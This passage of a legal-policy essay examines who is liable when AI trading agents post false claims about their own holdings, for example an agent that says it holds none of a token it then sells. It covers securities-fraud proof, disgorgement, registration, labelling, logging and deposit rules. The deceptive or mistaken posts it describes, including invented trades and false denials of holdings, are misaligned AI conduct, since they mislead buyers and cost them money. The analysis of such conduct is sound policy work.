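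Yao expects the record in the Shambaugh case to be just as scattered, across configuration files, scheduled tasks, drafts, prompts and platform logs. He proposes that if logs are missing or look self-serving, courts draw an adverse inference against whoever controlled the logging, meaning that they would assume the missing logs were unfavourable. This goes well beyond current federal practice, which lets a judge tell a jury to assume that lost electronic records were unfavourable only if a party had a duty to keep them and destroyed them intending to deprive the other side of them. That rule doesn't cover an operator who never switched logging on, because no records were destroyed. Yao's rule would remove an obvious incentive to keep no records, although it would be harsh on a hobbyist who didn't know logging was possible.

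Agents that trade are easier to trace than agents that write code, because most operators eventually want ordinary money. An investigator starts with the oldest transactions in the agent's wallet, since somebody had to send it the currency it uses to pay network fees. The investigator then follows the sale proceeds from address to address until they reach an exchange that checks its customers' identities. A subpoena to that exchange can produce a name. The same steps would work for tracing whoever created the RATHBUN token, or whoever bought $RUSSELL minutes before Truth Terminal mentioned it.

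The trail can break when coins pass through a mixing service, which pools many people's coins to hide whose are whose. Tracing firms also rely partly on inference when they decide that several addresses belong to one person. A federal judge nevertheless allowed such evidence in the 2024 trial of Roman Sterlingov, whom a jury convicted of running the mixing service Bitcoin Fog. Tracing evidence identifies whoever cashed out, who may not be the person who instructed the agent. The Ninth Circuit faced a similar problem in August 2026, when it held that under the federal hacking law a person, not an agentic tool, does the "accessing". Masnick and Moody (2026) note that the hard part is working out which person.

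### Reliance, loss and causation

Once a buyer suing under Rule 10b-5 has found the operator, she must prove a material falsehood and scienter. She must also prove that she relied on the post, that she lost money, and that the falsehood caused the loss.

A single buyer can prove reliance with a screenshot of the post and a record of her purchase two minutes later. If her own AI agent read the post and bought the token, its log may be better proof than her memory. Proving reliance is harder for thousands of buyers suing together, because a court can't examine what each of them read. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the Supreme Court let judges presume that investors rely on the market price if the market is efficient enough for the price to reflect public statements. *Halliburton* (2014) kept this presumption but let defendants defeat it by showing that the statement did not move the price.

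The presumption works well for shares in a large company, but a three-day-old memecoin may not trade in an efficient market. Memecoin buyers also usually have to sue under state fraud law, where most courts require proof that each buyer knew of the statement. A class action over an agent's post about a memecoin would therefore be difficult even if everyone agreed that the post was a lie.

The presumption is also little help against people who stay in the background. Mitts expects private plaintiffs to struggle against hedge funds that work with social media posters but say nothing publicly. Someone who secretly pays an operator to have her agent deny a holding would have much the same protection.

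The Supreme Court held in *Dura Pharmaceuticals v. Broudo* (2005) that paying an inflated price does not by itself prove loss, because a buyer who resells while the price is still inflated has lost nothing. A buyer normally has to show that the price fell because the truth came out or because the danger concealed by the false statement came to pass. If all crypto prices fell that day, she has to separate the effect of the false statement from the effect of the wider fall.

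She also has to have traded while the lie was still affecting the price. Courts have been strict about this in spoofing cases, as Mitts describes. In *Gamma Traders v. Merrill Lynch* (2022), the Second Circuit held that trading on the same day as the spoofing was not enough. In 2025, a judge in New York recommended letting the drug company Northwest Biotherapeutics pursue its claim for about 40 million shares, which it had sold at prices tied to the closing price on days when spoofing allegedly occurred. The judge recommended dismissing the claim for about 234 million other shares because the company had not adequately alleged that the effect on the price lasted.

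Someone who bought a week after an agent's false post could run into the same difficulty. But false posts are easier to deal with in one respect, because anyone who links the wallet to the agent can publicly expose a false denial. With spoofing, there is no moment when the market learns the truth, because spoofers don't announce that their orders were fake.

### What a regulator can skip

The SEC doesn't have to prove that anyone relied on a false statement or lost money. Until recently it was less clear whether the SEC could take a wrongdoer's profits, a remedy called disgorgement, without proving that investors had lost money.

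On 4 June 2026, the Supreme Court unanimously held that the SEC can obtain disgorgement without showing that investors lost money. The SEC wanted more than $4.1 million from the defendant, Mr. Sripetch, who had run fraudulent penny-stock schemes. According to Katten's *The Supreme Court Rejects Further Limits on SEC Disgorgement*, he argued that the agency had no evidence of investors' losses, so there were no victims to receive the money. *Supreme Court Rejects Investor Loss Requirement for SEC Disgorgement* (Cadigan, Shah and Skey, 2026) quotes the Court's reasoning that traditional equitable principles "do not require a showing of pecuniary loss". *Liu v. SEC* (2020) still confines disgorgement to the defendant's net profits, as Mondaq explains.

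Under the ruling, the SEC could recover an operator's profits from an agent's false post even if nobody lost money, for example because the token's price kept rising for unrelated reasons. If the token is a commodity, the CFTC has its own statutory power to seek disgorgement, as well as restitution for people who lost money.

### Suits against people outside the company

Investors have traditionally sued the company that issued the shares, or its managers. Mitts argues that the future of private securities litigation lies in suing others, such as traders and people who post on social media. He sees fraud under Rule 10b-5 as an economic tort, a wrong that one market participant does to another, so it shouldn't matter whether the liar works for the company, because a false price does the same damage either way. An outsider has less influence over the price than a chief executive, but there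 are far more outsiders, and they can often sell their whole position at once. In an earlier study of 2,900 articles attacking companies on the website Seeking Alpha, Mitts found that share prices fell after pseudonymous articles and then sharply reversed. He estimated the resulting mispricing at more than $20.1 billion.

One of his examples closely resembles an agent lying about its wallet. In *United States v. Nielsen* (2022), prosecutors alleged that a man posted on a message board that his shares were "locked up" and sold 300,000 of them the same day. He also allegedly placed fake orders for 2 million shares and posted about the demand without revealing that it came from him. An agent with a trading account and an X account could do the same.

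Mitts supports his prediction with individual cases, not a count of suits, so his evidence that courts will hear such claims is stronger than his evidence that the claims are multiplying. In his early example, investors sued Elon Musk over his 2018 tweet about taking Tesla private and lost before the jury, even though they had persuaded the judge that the tweet was false and that Musk had scienter.

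A later case went better for them. In March 2026 a San Francisco jury found that Musk had misled Twitter's shareholders in 2022, when he was trying to get out of buying the company. The two misleading tweets said that the deal was "temporarily on hold" and that it "cannot move forward", according to The D&O Diary's *Jury in Rare Securities Suit Trial Finds Musk Misled Twitter Investors* (2026). The jury rejected the claim of a broader scheme. It also calculated how much his statements had lowered the share price on each trading day over about five months. The total he owes will depend on the claims shareholders submit, Fortune (2026) reports. Bloomberg Government's *Musk Misled Twitter Investors Before 2022 Buyout, Jury Says* (2026) reports that his lawyers promised an appeal.

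The verdict is good support for Mitts's legal argument. It is weaker evidence about cases involving hobbyists' agents, because lawyers had an obvious reason to spend years suing one of the richest people in the world.

### A worked example

Suppose an agent often praises a token and holds 20 million units of it in its wallet. At $0.010 each, they are worth $200,000. The agent posts "I hold none". Followers conclude that its praise is unbiased, and the price rises to $0.014. The agent then sells everything at an average of $0.013 and receives $260,000.

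The gain tied to the post is 20 million × ($0.013 − $0.010), or $60,000. If the agent had bought the tokens at $0.002, it was already $160,000 ahead before it posted, but the lie did not produce that profit. A court ordering disgorgement would probably deduct trading fees from the $60,000.

Suppose someone buys 100,000 tokens at $0.014, paying $1,400. People discover the wallet, the price falls to $0.009, and her tokens are now worth $900, a loss of $500. Damages under Rule 10b-5 are usually the difference between what she paid and what she would have paid without the fraud. Without the post she would have paid $1,000, so she overpaid by $400. The other $100 comes from the price falling below its original $0.010, and the operator would argue that something else caused that further fall.

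These figures depend on several assumptions:

- Without the post, the price would have stayed at $0.010, and nothing else contributed to the rise.
- The wallet could have sold all its tokens at $0.010. In a thin market, selling so many would have lowered the price, so the true gain from the post would be larger.
- The buyer still held her tokens when the truth came out.
- The law treats the post as the operator's statement, and she had the required state of mind.

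The first assumption, that the lie should be compared with silence, is the most debatable, because a court could compare it with the truth instead. If the agent had posted "I hold 20 million and may sell today", the price might have dropped to $0.009 immediately, and the buyer's overpayment would then be the full $500. The operator would prefer the comparison with silence, because operators usually have no duty to mention their holdings.

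The operator might also argue that the price fell because the agent sold, not because it lied. That argument is weak here because the lie hid the risk that a large holder would sell.

The result changes if buyers can see the wallet and know it belongs to the agent. The table compares three cases, each with a final price of $0.009. The middle column shows a halfway case.

| | Nobody knows about the wallet | Some buyers check it | Every buyer checks it |
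|---|---|---|---|
| Price after the post | $0.014 | $0.012 | $0.010 |
| Agent's average selling price | $0.013 | $0.0115 | $0.010 |
| Gain tied to the post | $60,000 | $30,000 | $0 |
| Loss on 100,000 tokens bought at the higher price | $500 | $300 | $100 |
| Overpayment | $400 | $200 | $0 |

When every buyer checks, the lie has no effect, and the remaining $100 is an ordinary trading loss. Lawyers call this defence "truth on the market". It would be hard to maintain if the price had jumped by 40% after the denial, because the jump suggests that most buyers had not looked or recognised the wallet. A buyer who had looked would still lose her own claim, since she knew the post was false.

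Mitts discusses a broader version of the defence, that everyone on Wall Street knows such things go on. He answers that fraud was also common knowledge when Congress passed the securities laws, and that a practice can be widespread and still do harm. His answer is a good reason to keep the practice illegal, but it doesn't help a particular buyer show that she was deceived.

The operator could owe buyers much more than she gained. The buyers of the wallet's 20 million tokens overpaid by $60,000 in total. If another 30 million tokens changed hands at the same average price, those buyers overpaid by a further $90,000, but that money went to other sellers. If all these buyers kept their tokens until the truth came out, a class action could claim $150,000. A lawyer working for a third of that would earn at most $50,000, and an economist's analysis of the price could easily cost more. A regulator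 is therefore the most likely source of repayment. If an agency recovered the $60,000 and divided it among all the buyers in proportion to their losses, our buyer would get back $160 of her $400.

### Why product liability seldom helps

A buyer who can't find the operator may want to sue the company that made the model under product liability, which often requires no proof of fault. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, explain that US courts decide case by case whether software is a product or a service, and that a service provider is usually liable only for negligence. They think agents look more like services as they become more autonomous, which would make it more likely that the buyer has to prove negligence.

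The buyer has a more basic problem. Her tokens are intact but worth less than she paid, and product liability rarely covers purely financial losses. It doesn't usually cover damage to the defective product itself either. In *East River Steamship v. Transamerica Delaval* (1986), defective turbines damaged only themselves, and the Supreme Court limited the companies that had chartered the ships to whatever remedies their contracts gave them. Judges worry that a mistake can cause financial losses to a practically unlimited number of people, as a false post about a token could.

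The EU's new Product Liability Directive keeps this limit. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly covers software, including AI systems. It compensates death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data that people don't use professionally. Under its preamble, pure economic loss should not by itself trigger liability. If a faulty agent erased the only copy of a consumer's wallet key, the consumer might have a claim for lost data, but a reader who bought a token because of the agent's post would not. The directive also excludes free and open-source software that nobody supplies commercially, which could rule out claims over some of the programs that run these agents.

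Even a physical injury may not be enough for a product liability claim when the defect is a false statement. In *Krone* (2021), an Austrian newspaper told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of minutes, and a reader suffered a toxic reaction. The EU's Court of Justice held under the previous directive that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product.

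European investors can still sue under national laws on fraud or negligence. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make fault easier to prove in AI cases but abandoned it in 2025.

### Operators who cannot pay

Mitts says that frauds by "shallow-pocketed" people may be unlikely to attract class actions. Many operators of posting agents are hobbyists. Unless the law requires them to carry insurance or leave a deposit, a plaintiff who wins may be able to collect only from the agent's wallet.

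A court can order an operator to hand over the wallet's contents and jail an operator who refuses for contempt, but it can't move the tokens without the key. Dollar-backed tokens are easier to reach because the companies that issue them can freeze them. In 2022, after a hacker stole from the exchange LCX, a New York court let LCX deliver legal papers to the unknown thief by sending his wallet a token with a link to them. The issuer of a dollar-backed token froze about $1.3 million of it in that wallet. Memecoins usually have no issuer with that power, and selling them in bulk raises much less than their quoted price. This happened to the man who received 52 million tokens from Lobstar Wilde.

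An operator may also declare bankruptcy. In the US, people can't use bankruptcy to escape debts for money they obtained by fraud, or for violations of securities law. But a merely careless operator whose agent lied about a memecoin could probably escape her debts to investors. Investors might cite *Bartenwerfer v. Buckley* (2023), in which the Supreme Court held that a woman still owed a debt that arose from her partner's fraud in selling their house, although she hadn't known about the fraud. They could argue that an operator is in the same position when her agent lies. But Bartenwerfer's partner was a person who could commit fraud, and investors would first have to persuade a court that somebody committed fraud when the agent lied.

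## What rules for agents' public statements should require

Fraud law applies after a false post has cost somebody money, and by then the operator may have disappeared or spent the proceeds. Several proposals would require operators to take steps beforehand, such as registering the agent, labelling its posts or leaving a deposit. A few are already law in Europe.

### Whether existing law is enough

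An operator who has an agent lie about its holdings can already face fraud charges, and a jury convicted Andrew Left under rules far older than AI agents. Federal enforcers have expressed confidence that their existing powers can handle AI, according to Mondaq. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Don't fear agentic AI. Fear Congress doing nothing about it* opposes a new AI agency and calls for Congress to find out what current law covers before adding to it.

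This view is largely right about liars but less so about careless operators. According to Mondaq, prosecutors will probably struggle to prove criminal intent and turn more often to civil statutes. Those statutes can reach a careless broker or seller of securities, because the SEC can use provisions that require only negligence. But if a hobbyist's agent carelessly misstates its holding of a memecoin, the FTC is the main agency left to act.

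On 23 June 2026 eight Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee published a letter asking the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, what protects investors now that retail brokerages let AI agents trade, and whether Congress needs to act (Orrick's *Democratic lawmakers press SEC on broker-dealer and AI developer responsibilities* (2026)). LexBlog points out that the developer, the platform and the user of a trading agent could each blame the others. Courts spent years on a similar question, whether crypto developers are responsible for what people do with their software, and never settled it.

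Joe Hall of Davis Polk thinks the law should focus less on who acted and more on "who is responsible for putting that system into the market". In the first of his five articles, from June 2026, he uses crypto as a cautionary example for Congress. In the last, he contrasts prompt legislation with the "trial-and-error enforcement approach we tried with crypto", as Davis Polk quotes him.

Tom Lin, a law professor at Temple University, prefers enforcement. According to The Regulatory Review's *AI and the Future of Market Manipulation*, he wants the SEC and the Justice Department to seek heavier penalties when brokers, asset managers and similar firms commit misconduct involving AI, and to be lenient with firms that tried to prevent it. He models this on the "culpability score" in federal sentencing guidelines, which rises with aggravating facts and falls if the company had a serious compliance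 programme. Some scholars object that this approach punishes similar violations unevenly. Lin responds that agencies should publish clear guidance alongside the penalties.

Hall has the better argument on fairness, since people should know the rules before they are punished. Lin is more persuasive on speed, because the Clarity Act, Congress's crypto bill, has stalled in the Senate and AI agents change faster than tokens did. But Lin's penalties are for financial firms, so they would do little about an agent like Truth Terminal. In Temple Law's *Artificial Intelligence, Misinformation, and Market Misconduct* (2026), Lin also recommends stress tests built around AI risks and advises small investors to hold passive investments for the long term, which is good advice but probably not new to people who buy memecoins.

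### A named person behind each agent

MJ Rathbun's operator came forward by choice and stayed anonymous. Compulsory registration would remove that choice. Under a proposal in AI Frontiers, a third-party registry would give an agent an identifier tied to a legal person. Like a licence plate, the identifier would not reveal the person's name, but people who deal with the agent could ask the registry to trace it.

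This would save a misled buyer most of the work of subpoenaing platforms and tracing coins between wallets. It would also help with Hall's vanishing defendant, because someone would have accepted responsibility before the agent first posted.

Registration conflicts with a strong American tradition of anonymous speech. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the Supreme Court struck down a ban on anonymous campaign leaflets. Registration also creates a physical danger, because criminals target people known to own crypto. In January 2025, kidnappers in France seized David Balland, a co-founder of the wallet company Ledger. Releasing names only on a court's order would address much of the constitutional objection, but a hacker who broke into the registry would still get a list of crypto owners.

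Evasion of a registration law may be the bigger problem. *The Agent Economy* (Xu, 2026) proposes a system in which an agent issues its own identity as soon as it starts running, without government approval or a human sponsor. Xu regards this independence as the goal. Anyone can already create a wallet without such approval or sponsorship, so the law would be hard to enforce on the blockchain itself.

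A registration rule would be easier to enforce where agents use ordinary companies' services. Coinbase and Robinhood already know who their customers are, and X can see which accounts post through its programming interface. Each could refuse to connect an unregistered agent. An operator with an account at an overseas exchange and a borrowed phone could still evade the rule, but most hobbyists wouldn't bother, since registering would take them only a few minutes.

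### Labels on automated posts

Labelling posts as written by software might have spared GOAT's holders some confusion about who wrote them, but it doesn't stop an agent from making false statements about its wallet. In memecoin markets, a label can help sell the token, because buyers like the idea of an AI acting alone. A labelling rule therefore needs penalties for passing off human posts as a bot's, as well as for presenting a bot as a person.

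Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026, when the Commission and national authorities began enforcing it (EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026)). It requires providers to design AI systems so that people know they are interacting with AI, unless that is obvious. A provider is someone who develops a system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under their own name. Fines can reach 3% of turnover, according to PPC Land's *EU AI content rules force publishers to label*.

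The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) cover bots on social networks and say that AI agents must also disclose "the person on whose behalf they are acting". This is the closest thing to a named-person rule now in force, but it is fragile because the guidelines are not binding. Article 50 itself requires only that people know they are dealing with AI, and the EU's Court of Justice could read it more narrowly than the guidelines do.

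The Act's exemption for hobbyists is narrower than it first appears. It applies to deployers, the people who use an AI system, only if they use it for a purely personal, non-professional activity. The Commission considers anyone who regularly earns money from the activity to be acting professionally, which would probably include an operator who collects trading fees every day. The exemption doesn't cover providers, and a hobbyist who builds her own agent may be one. The rules also apply to providers and deployers outside the EU if people in the EU use the output and the operator could foresee that. Platforms that merely carry the posts have no duties under Article 50, though the Commission encourages them to keep labels in place.

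Deployers have a separate duty to label AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest. It is unclear whether a post about a small token qualifies. The duty does not apply to text that a person has reviewed and for which someone takes editorial responsibility. This exception is useful because it gives European operators a reason to read their agents' posts, whereas *Janus* gives American operators a reason not to.

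California's bot law, in force since July 2019, is much narrower. It bans using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to deceive them into a purchase or sale of goods or services, or to influence their vote. Disclosing the bot is a complete defence, so an agent that calls itself an AI in its profile complies with the law no matter how badly it misstates its holdings. A token also may not count as a good or service. An earlier draft went further, but the legislature narrowed it after the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, warned that it would threaten anonymous speech.

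The First Amendment limits how much more disclosure US lawmakers can require. Under *Zauderer* (1985), governments may require advertisers to include "purely factual and uncontroversial" information if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and not unduly burdensome. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court refused to extend that lenient test to notices about abortion that California required some clinics to post. A law requiring a label on every automated post, including a bot's poems, would be difficult to defend under these cases.

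A rule limited to financial stakes is easier to defend under the First Amendment. In *SEC v. Wall Street Publishing Institute* (1988), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment did not stop the SEC from making a stock magazine disclose payments for its articles. Operators might not get full constitutional protection for a model's words in any case. In May 2025, in a suit against the chatbot company Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold at that early stage that a chatbot's output is speech.

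### Holdings taken from the account

The most direct way to prevent false claims about a wallet's holdings is to have ordinary code state them instead of the model. Just before each post, the code would read the balance from the blockchain or brokerage account and add a line such as "This account holds 20 million units, 60% of its value. Its operator holds 5 million elsewhere. Last sale: 3 May." The code would also block any post in which the model described the holdings itself.

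This would catch errors from stale or incomplete notes, such as Lobstar Wilde's, as well as invented trades and sales that the agent wrongly believes it completed. The filter would sometimes fail, because an agent can also deny something with a phrase like "not my circus". A competent hobbyist could perhaps program it in a weekend, and running it would cost almost nothing. Manifold already shows bettors' trades beside their comments, but no legislature or regulator appears to have proposed the same for agents that post elsewhere.

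The obvious way to evade the rule is to use a second wallet, because code can read only the accounts an operator lists. Lawmakers could require her to list all her accounts and sign the list. If she left one off, she would then have lied herself. This would help investors, who would no longer have to work out what information a model had or whether anyone meant it to deceive.

Publishing a position lets others copy it or trade against it, so traders with brokerage accounts would object more than traders on a blockchain, where balances are already public. Disclosing positions in broad bands, such as "more than half of this account", would give readers most of what they need while revealing less to rivals.

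Many readers will skip the disclosure line. Disclosure can also backfire. In a 2005 experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, advisers who had to reveal a conflict of interest gave more biased advice, and the people they advised did not discount it enough. But some readers are software. If the line has a standard format, a wallet app could warn its user before a purchase, and another trading agent could ignore praise for a token from any account that owns it. Unread disclosures are therefore a less serious problem here than in a prospectus.

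### Supervision, records and order identifiers

US brokerages must supervise what their staff tell the public and keep records of it. A senior employee generally approves advertisements before publication. Posts in live online discussions don't need approval in advance, but the firm has to supervise them, usually by checking a sample, and keep copies for at least three years.

An operator could comply with the lighter version. An agent that posts every half hour publishes 1,440 posts in 30 days, and a 5% sample would be 72 posts, which take about an hour to read. She would also keep the prompts, memory files, model outputs and tool calls, which are text and cost little to store. With those records, investors could find out whether she had told the agent to lie, and an honest operator could prove that she hadn't.

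JD Supra's *When AI Agents Misbehave* suggests that organisations treat deploying an agent like hiring an employee with signing authority. They would document the limits of its authority, give it its own login credentials, monitor it and keep a way to switch it off. This is sensible for a fund but rather burdensome for someone with $300 in a wallet. A rule could start with the logs, which cost little, and add sampling once an agent has a large audience or account.

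However, it would be a mistake to exempt agents based only on the value of the wallet. A memecoin can rise as fast as GOAT did in its first week, so an agent could lose its exemption while its operator is asleep. Operators could also split the money between wallets to stay exempt. The threshold should at least apply to the combined value, on the day of the post, of every account the operator controls.

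Logs kept by the operator are easy to lose, so regulators also want records from the market. Since January 2018, the EU's rules on financial markets, MiFID II, have required trading venues to be able to identify which orders come from algorithms, which algorithm created each one, and who initiated the order. CME, the largest US futures exchange operator, also requires orders to show whether a person or a program generated them.

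If an agent used one identifier for both its orders and its posts, an investigator could match them and see that it had praised a share at 14:02 and sold it at 14:31. MiFID II's identifiers cover trading firms' own algorithms, but when a retail customer's agent sends an order, the records generally show the customer as the person who decided, and nobody attaches identifiers to posts. Brokers would have to pay for software changes to extend the system, and it would still miss trades on decentralised exchanges, where most new memecoins trade. It would be most useful for the agents that Coinbase and Robinhood now offer.

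### The SEC's withdrawn conflicts rule

In July 2023 the SEC proposed that brokers and advisers that used predictive technology to interact with investors should have to look for conflicts of interest and eliminate or neutralise any that put the firm's interests first. Disclosing the conflict would not have been enough. A broker whose agent recommended shares the firm was selling would have had to change what the agent said or what the firm traded.

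Better Markets, a group that campaigns for tighter financial regulation, supported the proposal. According to Jim Hamilton's blog, Better Markets compared trading apps to products that use behavioural psychology to keep people hooked, and wanted to stop brokers from turning small investors into "investing addicts". Industry groups and the two Republican commissioners who voted against the proposal thought its definition of covered technology was far too broad. The definition included any "analytical, technological, or computational function" that guides investment behaviour, which could cover a spreadsheet. They also saw no reason to abandon the usual approach of disclosing conflicts of interest.

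The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025, along with 13 others, after a change of administration. It gave no reason specific to this rule, saying only that it did not intend to finalise any of them and would start again if it wanted to act. Critics were right that the rule was too broad, but a new version limited to software that recommends particular investments would avoid most of that problem. The withdrawal is a smaller loss for the regulation of agents that post publicly than it seems, because the rule would have bound only brokers and advisers, who already have the broadest duties.

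### A duty to correct

Under this rule, an operator who learned that her agent had posted something false about its stake would have to say so promptly, where the original readers would see it. Until she did, she would have to stop the agent from trading in that asset. Several federal appeals courts already recognise a version of this duty under Rule 10b-5, for speakers who discover that a statement was false when they made it. Putting the duty in a statute would extend it to tokens that are not securities.

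False statements need to be corrected quickly. In May 2023, an AI-generated image of an explosion at the Pentagon erased $500 billion of stock market value within minutes, The Regulatory Review reports, and prices recovered soon after officials denied the explosion. Officials are rarely in a position to correct rumours about a memecoin, so the agent's operator is usually the only one who can.

Deleting a false post shouldn't count as correcting it, because deletion hides the evidence and doesn't inform people who have already bought. The rule should require a reply to the original post and a pinned notice, both of which take a minute.

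A duty triggered by knowledge gives operators a reason to avoid knowing. The law could instead make the duty begin when a daily comparison of posts and balances would have revealed the error, even if the operator never made that comparison, so that she would gain nothing by not looking. A hobbyist might break such a rule by accident while on holiday, but she could avoid this by switching the agent off before she leaves.

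### Insurance and deposits

None of these duties repays a buyer if the operator has no money, but a compulsory deposit would. Before an agent could post about assets it trades, its operator would have to deposit money with an exchange or other custodian, which would pay it out if a court or regulator ordered it to. Many US states already require money-transfer companies to post bonds for similar reasons.

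The size of the deposit is hard to set. In the earlier example of an agent with a $200,000 wallet, a false denial earned the operator $60,000 and left buyers with claims of $150,000. A deposit of a quarter of the wallet, or $50,000, would cover most of the operator's gain but only a third of the buyers' claims. Covering all the claims would take three-quarters of the wallet. A requirement that high would end most hobby projects but have little effect on rich operators.

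Insurance spreads the cost, and insurers might insist on balance checks before issuing a policy. But liability policies usually exclude deliberate fraud, so buyers would be covered only for mistakes. Insurers also lack data. Haykel (2025), in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, a report for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), calls the shortage of data on losses a "critical bottleneck" for no-fault funds, which would pay victims of AI agents regardless of who was to blame. He proposes federal incident reporting to collect this data, and a pilot fund for agents that handle money, limited to unauthorised transactions above a minimum size.

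Haykel also warns that the safest companies may leave a voluntary fund so as not to subsidise the rest, and that companies may spend less on safety if they know the fund will pay. He points to the US fund for oil spills as a partial answer, since it can pay victims first and then recover the money from whoever spilled the oil. A fund for false posts would also risk paying fake victims, because anybody can create wallets, buy a token from themselves and claim to have believed the post. Haykel's idea of starting with unauthorised transactions is wiser, because a bank or exchange can confirm that those happened.

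Xu proposes instead that agents stake their reputation as collateral. A bad record would follow the agent, and others would stop dealing with it. That might discipline a well-known agent, but it would not repay anyone, and an operator could start again under a new name without penalty.

### Strict liability, negligence or a safe harbour

The rules must also specify when an operator is liable for a false post. The main options are strict liability, which applies even if she was careful; negligence, which applies only if she was careless; and a safe harbour, which protects her if she followed a fixed list of controls.

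Suppose, for illustration, that an agent without an automatic balance check has a 1% chance each year of making a false post that costs buyers $150,000, an average loss of $1,500 a year. A check costs $200 a year and reduces the chance to 0.1%, which lowers the average loss to $150 a year. The check is worth having, but whether the operator buys it depends on how much of the buyers' losses she would have to pay.

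| Rule | Her expected yearly cost without the check | With the check |
|---|---|---|
| Liability only for fraud, and she never reads the posts | $0 | $200 |
| Strict liability, and she can pay in full | $1,500 | $350 |
| Negligence, and investors can always prove carelessness | $1,500 | $200 |
| Safe harbour for operators with the check, strict liability for the rest | $1,500 | $200 |
| Strict liability, and she has only $5,000 to lose | $50 | $205 |
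| Strict liability, and she has a $50,000 deposit to lose | $500 | $250 |

If only fraud is punishable, not checking is the cheapest choice. Any of the other rules makes the check worthwhile for an operator with enough money. Strict liability doesn't make it worthwhile for an operator with $5,000, because she can't lose more than she has. A deposit changes her decision. The figures don't account for conscience and embarrassment, which probably keep many hobbyists honest already.

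A negligence rule deters carelessness only if investors can prove it often enough. The operator in the example would save money by skipping the check if investors could prove carelessness in fewer than about 13% of cases, and missing logs could easily reduce the share to that level. Jones Walker argues that defendants gain less by pointing to a machine's autonomy than by showing how they limited and tested it, which gives an operator some reason to keep records. California's AB 316 adds to that reason by barring defendants from claiming that the AI acted by itself. But even a careful operator has some reason not to keep logs, because they also record every warning she failed to act on.

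Haykel would presume developers liable, unless they rebut the presumption, when someone is harmed because an agent departed from published reliability methods or industry best practice. He chooses developers because they can usually prevent harm at the lowest cost. For a false statement about a wallet, the operator can do so at far lower cost, since she has access to the balance and the developer doesn't know the wallet exists. The presumption makes sense here if lawmakers apply it to the operator instead.

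He also warns about rules on shared fault. In four states and the District of Columbia, a victim who is even 1% to blame for an injury recovers nothing in a negligence suit. In 33 other states, a victim recovers nothing once their share of the blame passes about half. A reader who ignored a public wallet address might recover nothing for negligence in Virginia but some of their losses in New York. A statute on agents' statements could provide that readers have no duty to check.

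Operators like safe harbours because operators then know in advance what they have to do. Haykel describes two American bills from 2025, neither of which is well suited to false posts. California's SB 813 would give developers a defence if a private body certified them, but only in suits over personal injury or property damage, which rarely help investors. The federal RISE Act would shield developers from claims over errors when licensed professionals use their systems, provided the developers publish detailed documentation. A financial adviser whose agent misstated its holdings would then be the only one liable for the misstatement.

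Haykel's main criticism of SB 813 is that the private certifiers would compete for customers and might do so by being lenient. Controls can also go out of date within months. The Clarity Act's proposed sandbox, a supervised trial period for new financial products, would partly address outdated controls. Croke Fairchild's *The Agent Economy in CLARITY* (2026) describes a two-year limit, with one more year for firms making "demonstrable progress" towards leaving, and regulators could remove firms that broke the conditions. A safe harbour for posting agents could expire in the same way unless the operator showed that her controls still worked.

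Safe harbours have another weakness that expiry doesn't fix. Suppose a further precaution costing $50 would remove the remaining $150 of yearly risk. A strictly liable operator would pay for it, but one in a safe harbour has no financial reason to and may treat the list as paperwork. A safe harbour that required only that a system send warnings would protect a firm like Knight Capital, whose staff left such emails unread.

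Strict liability for everything an agent posts would be too harsh, but it suits claims about the agent's own holdings, which the operator, unlike most readers, can check automatically. It would also avoid long disputes over what the operator knew. Capping damages at what the operator gained from the false post would keep an honest mistake from ruining a hobbyist, but operators who ignored a complaint or hid a wallet should owe full damages. Many buyers would still not recover all their losses, but operators would have no financial reason to leave the posts unread.
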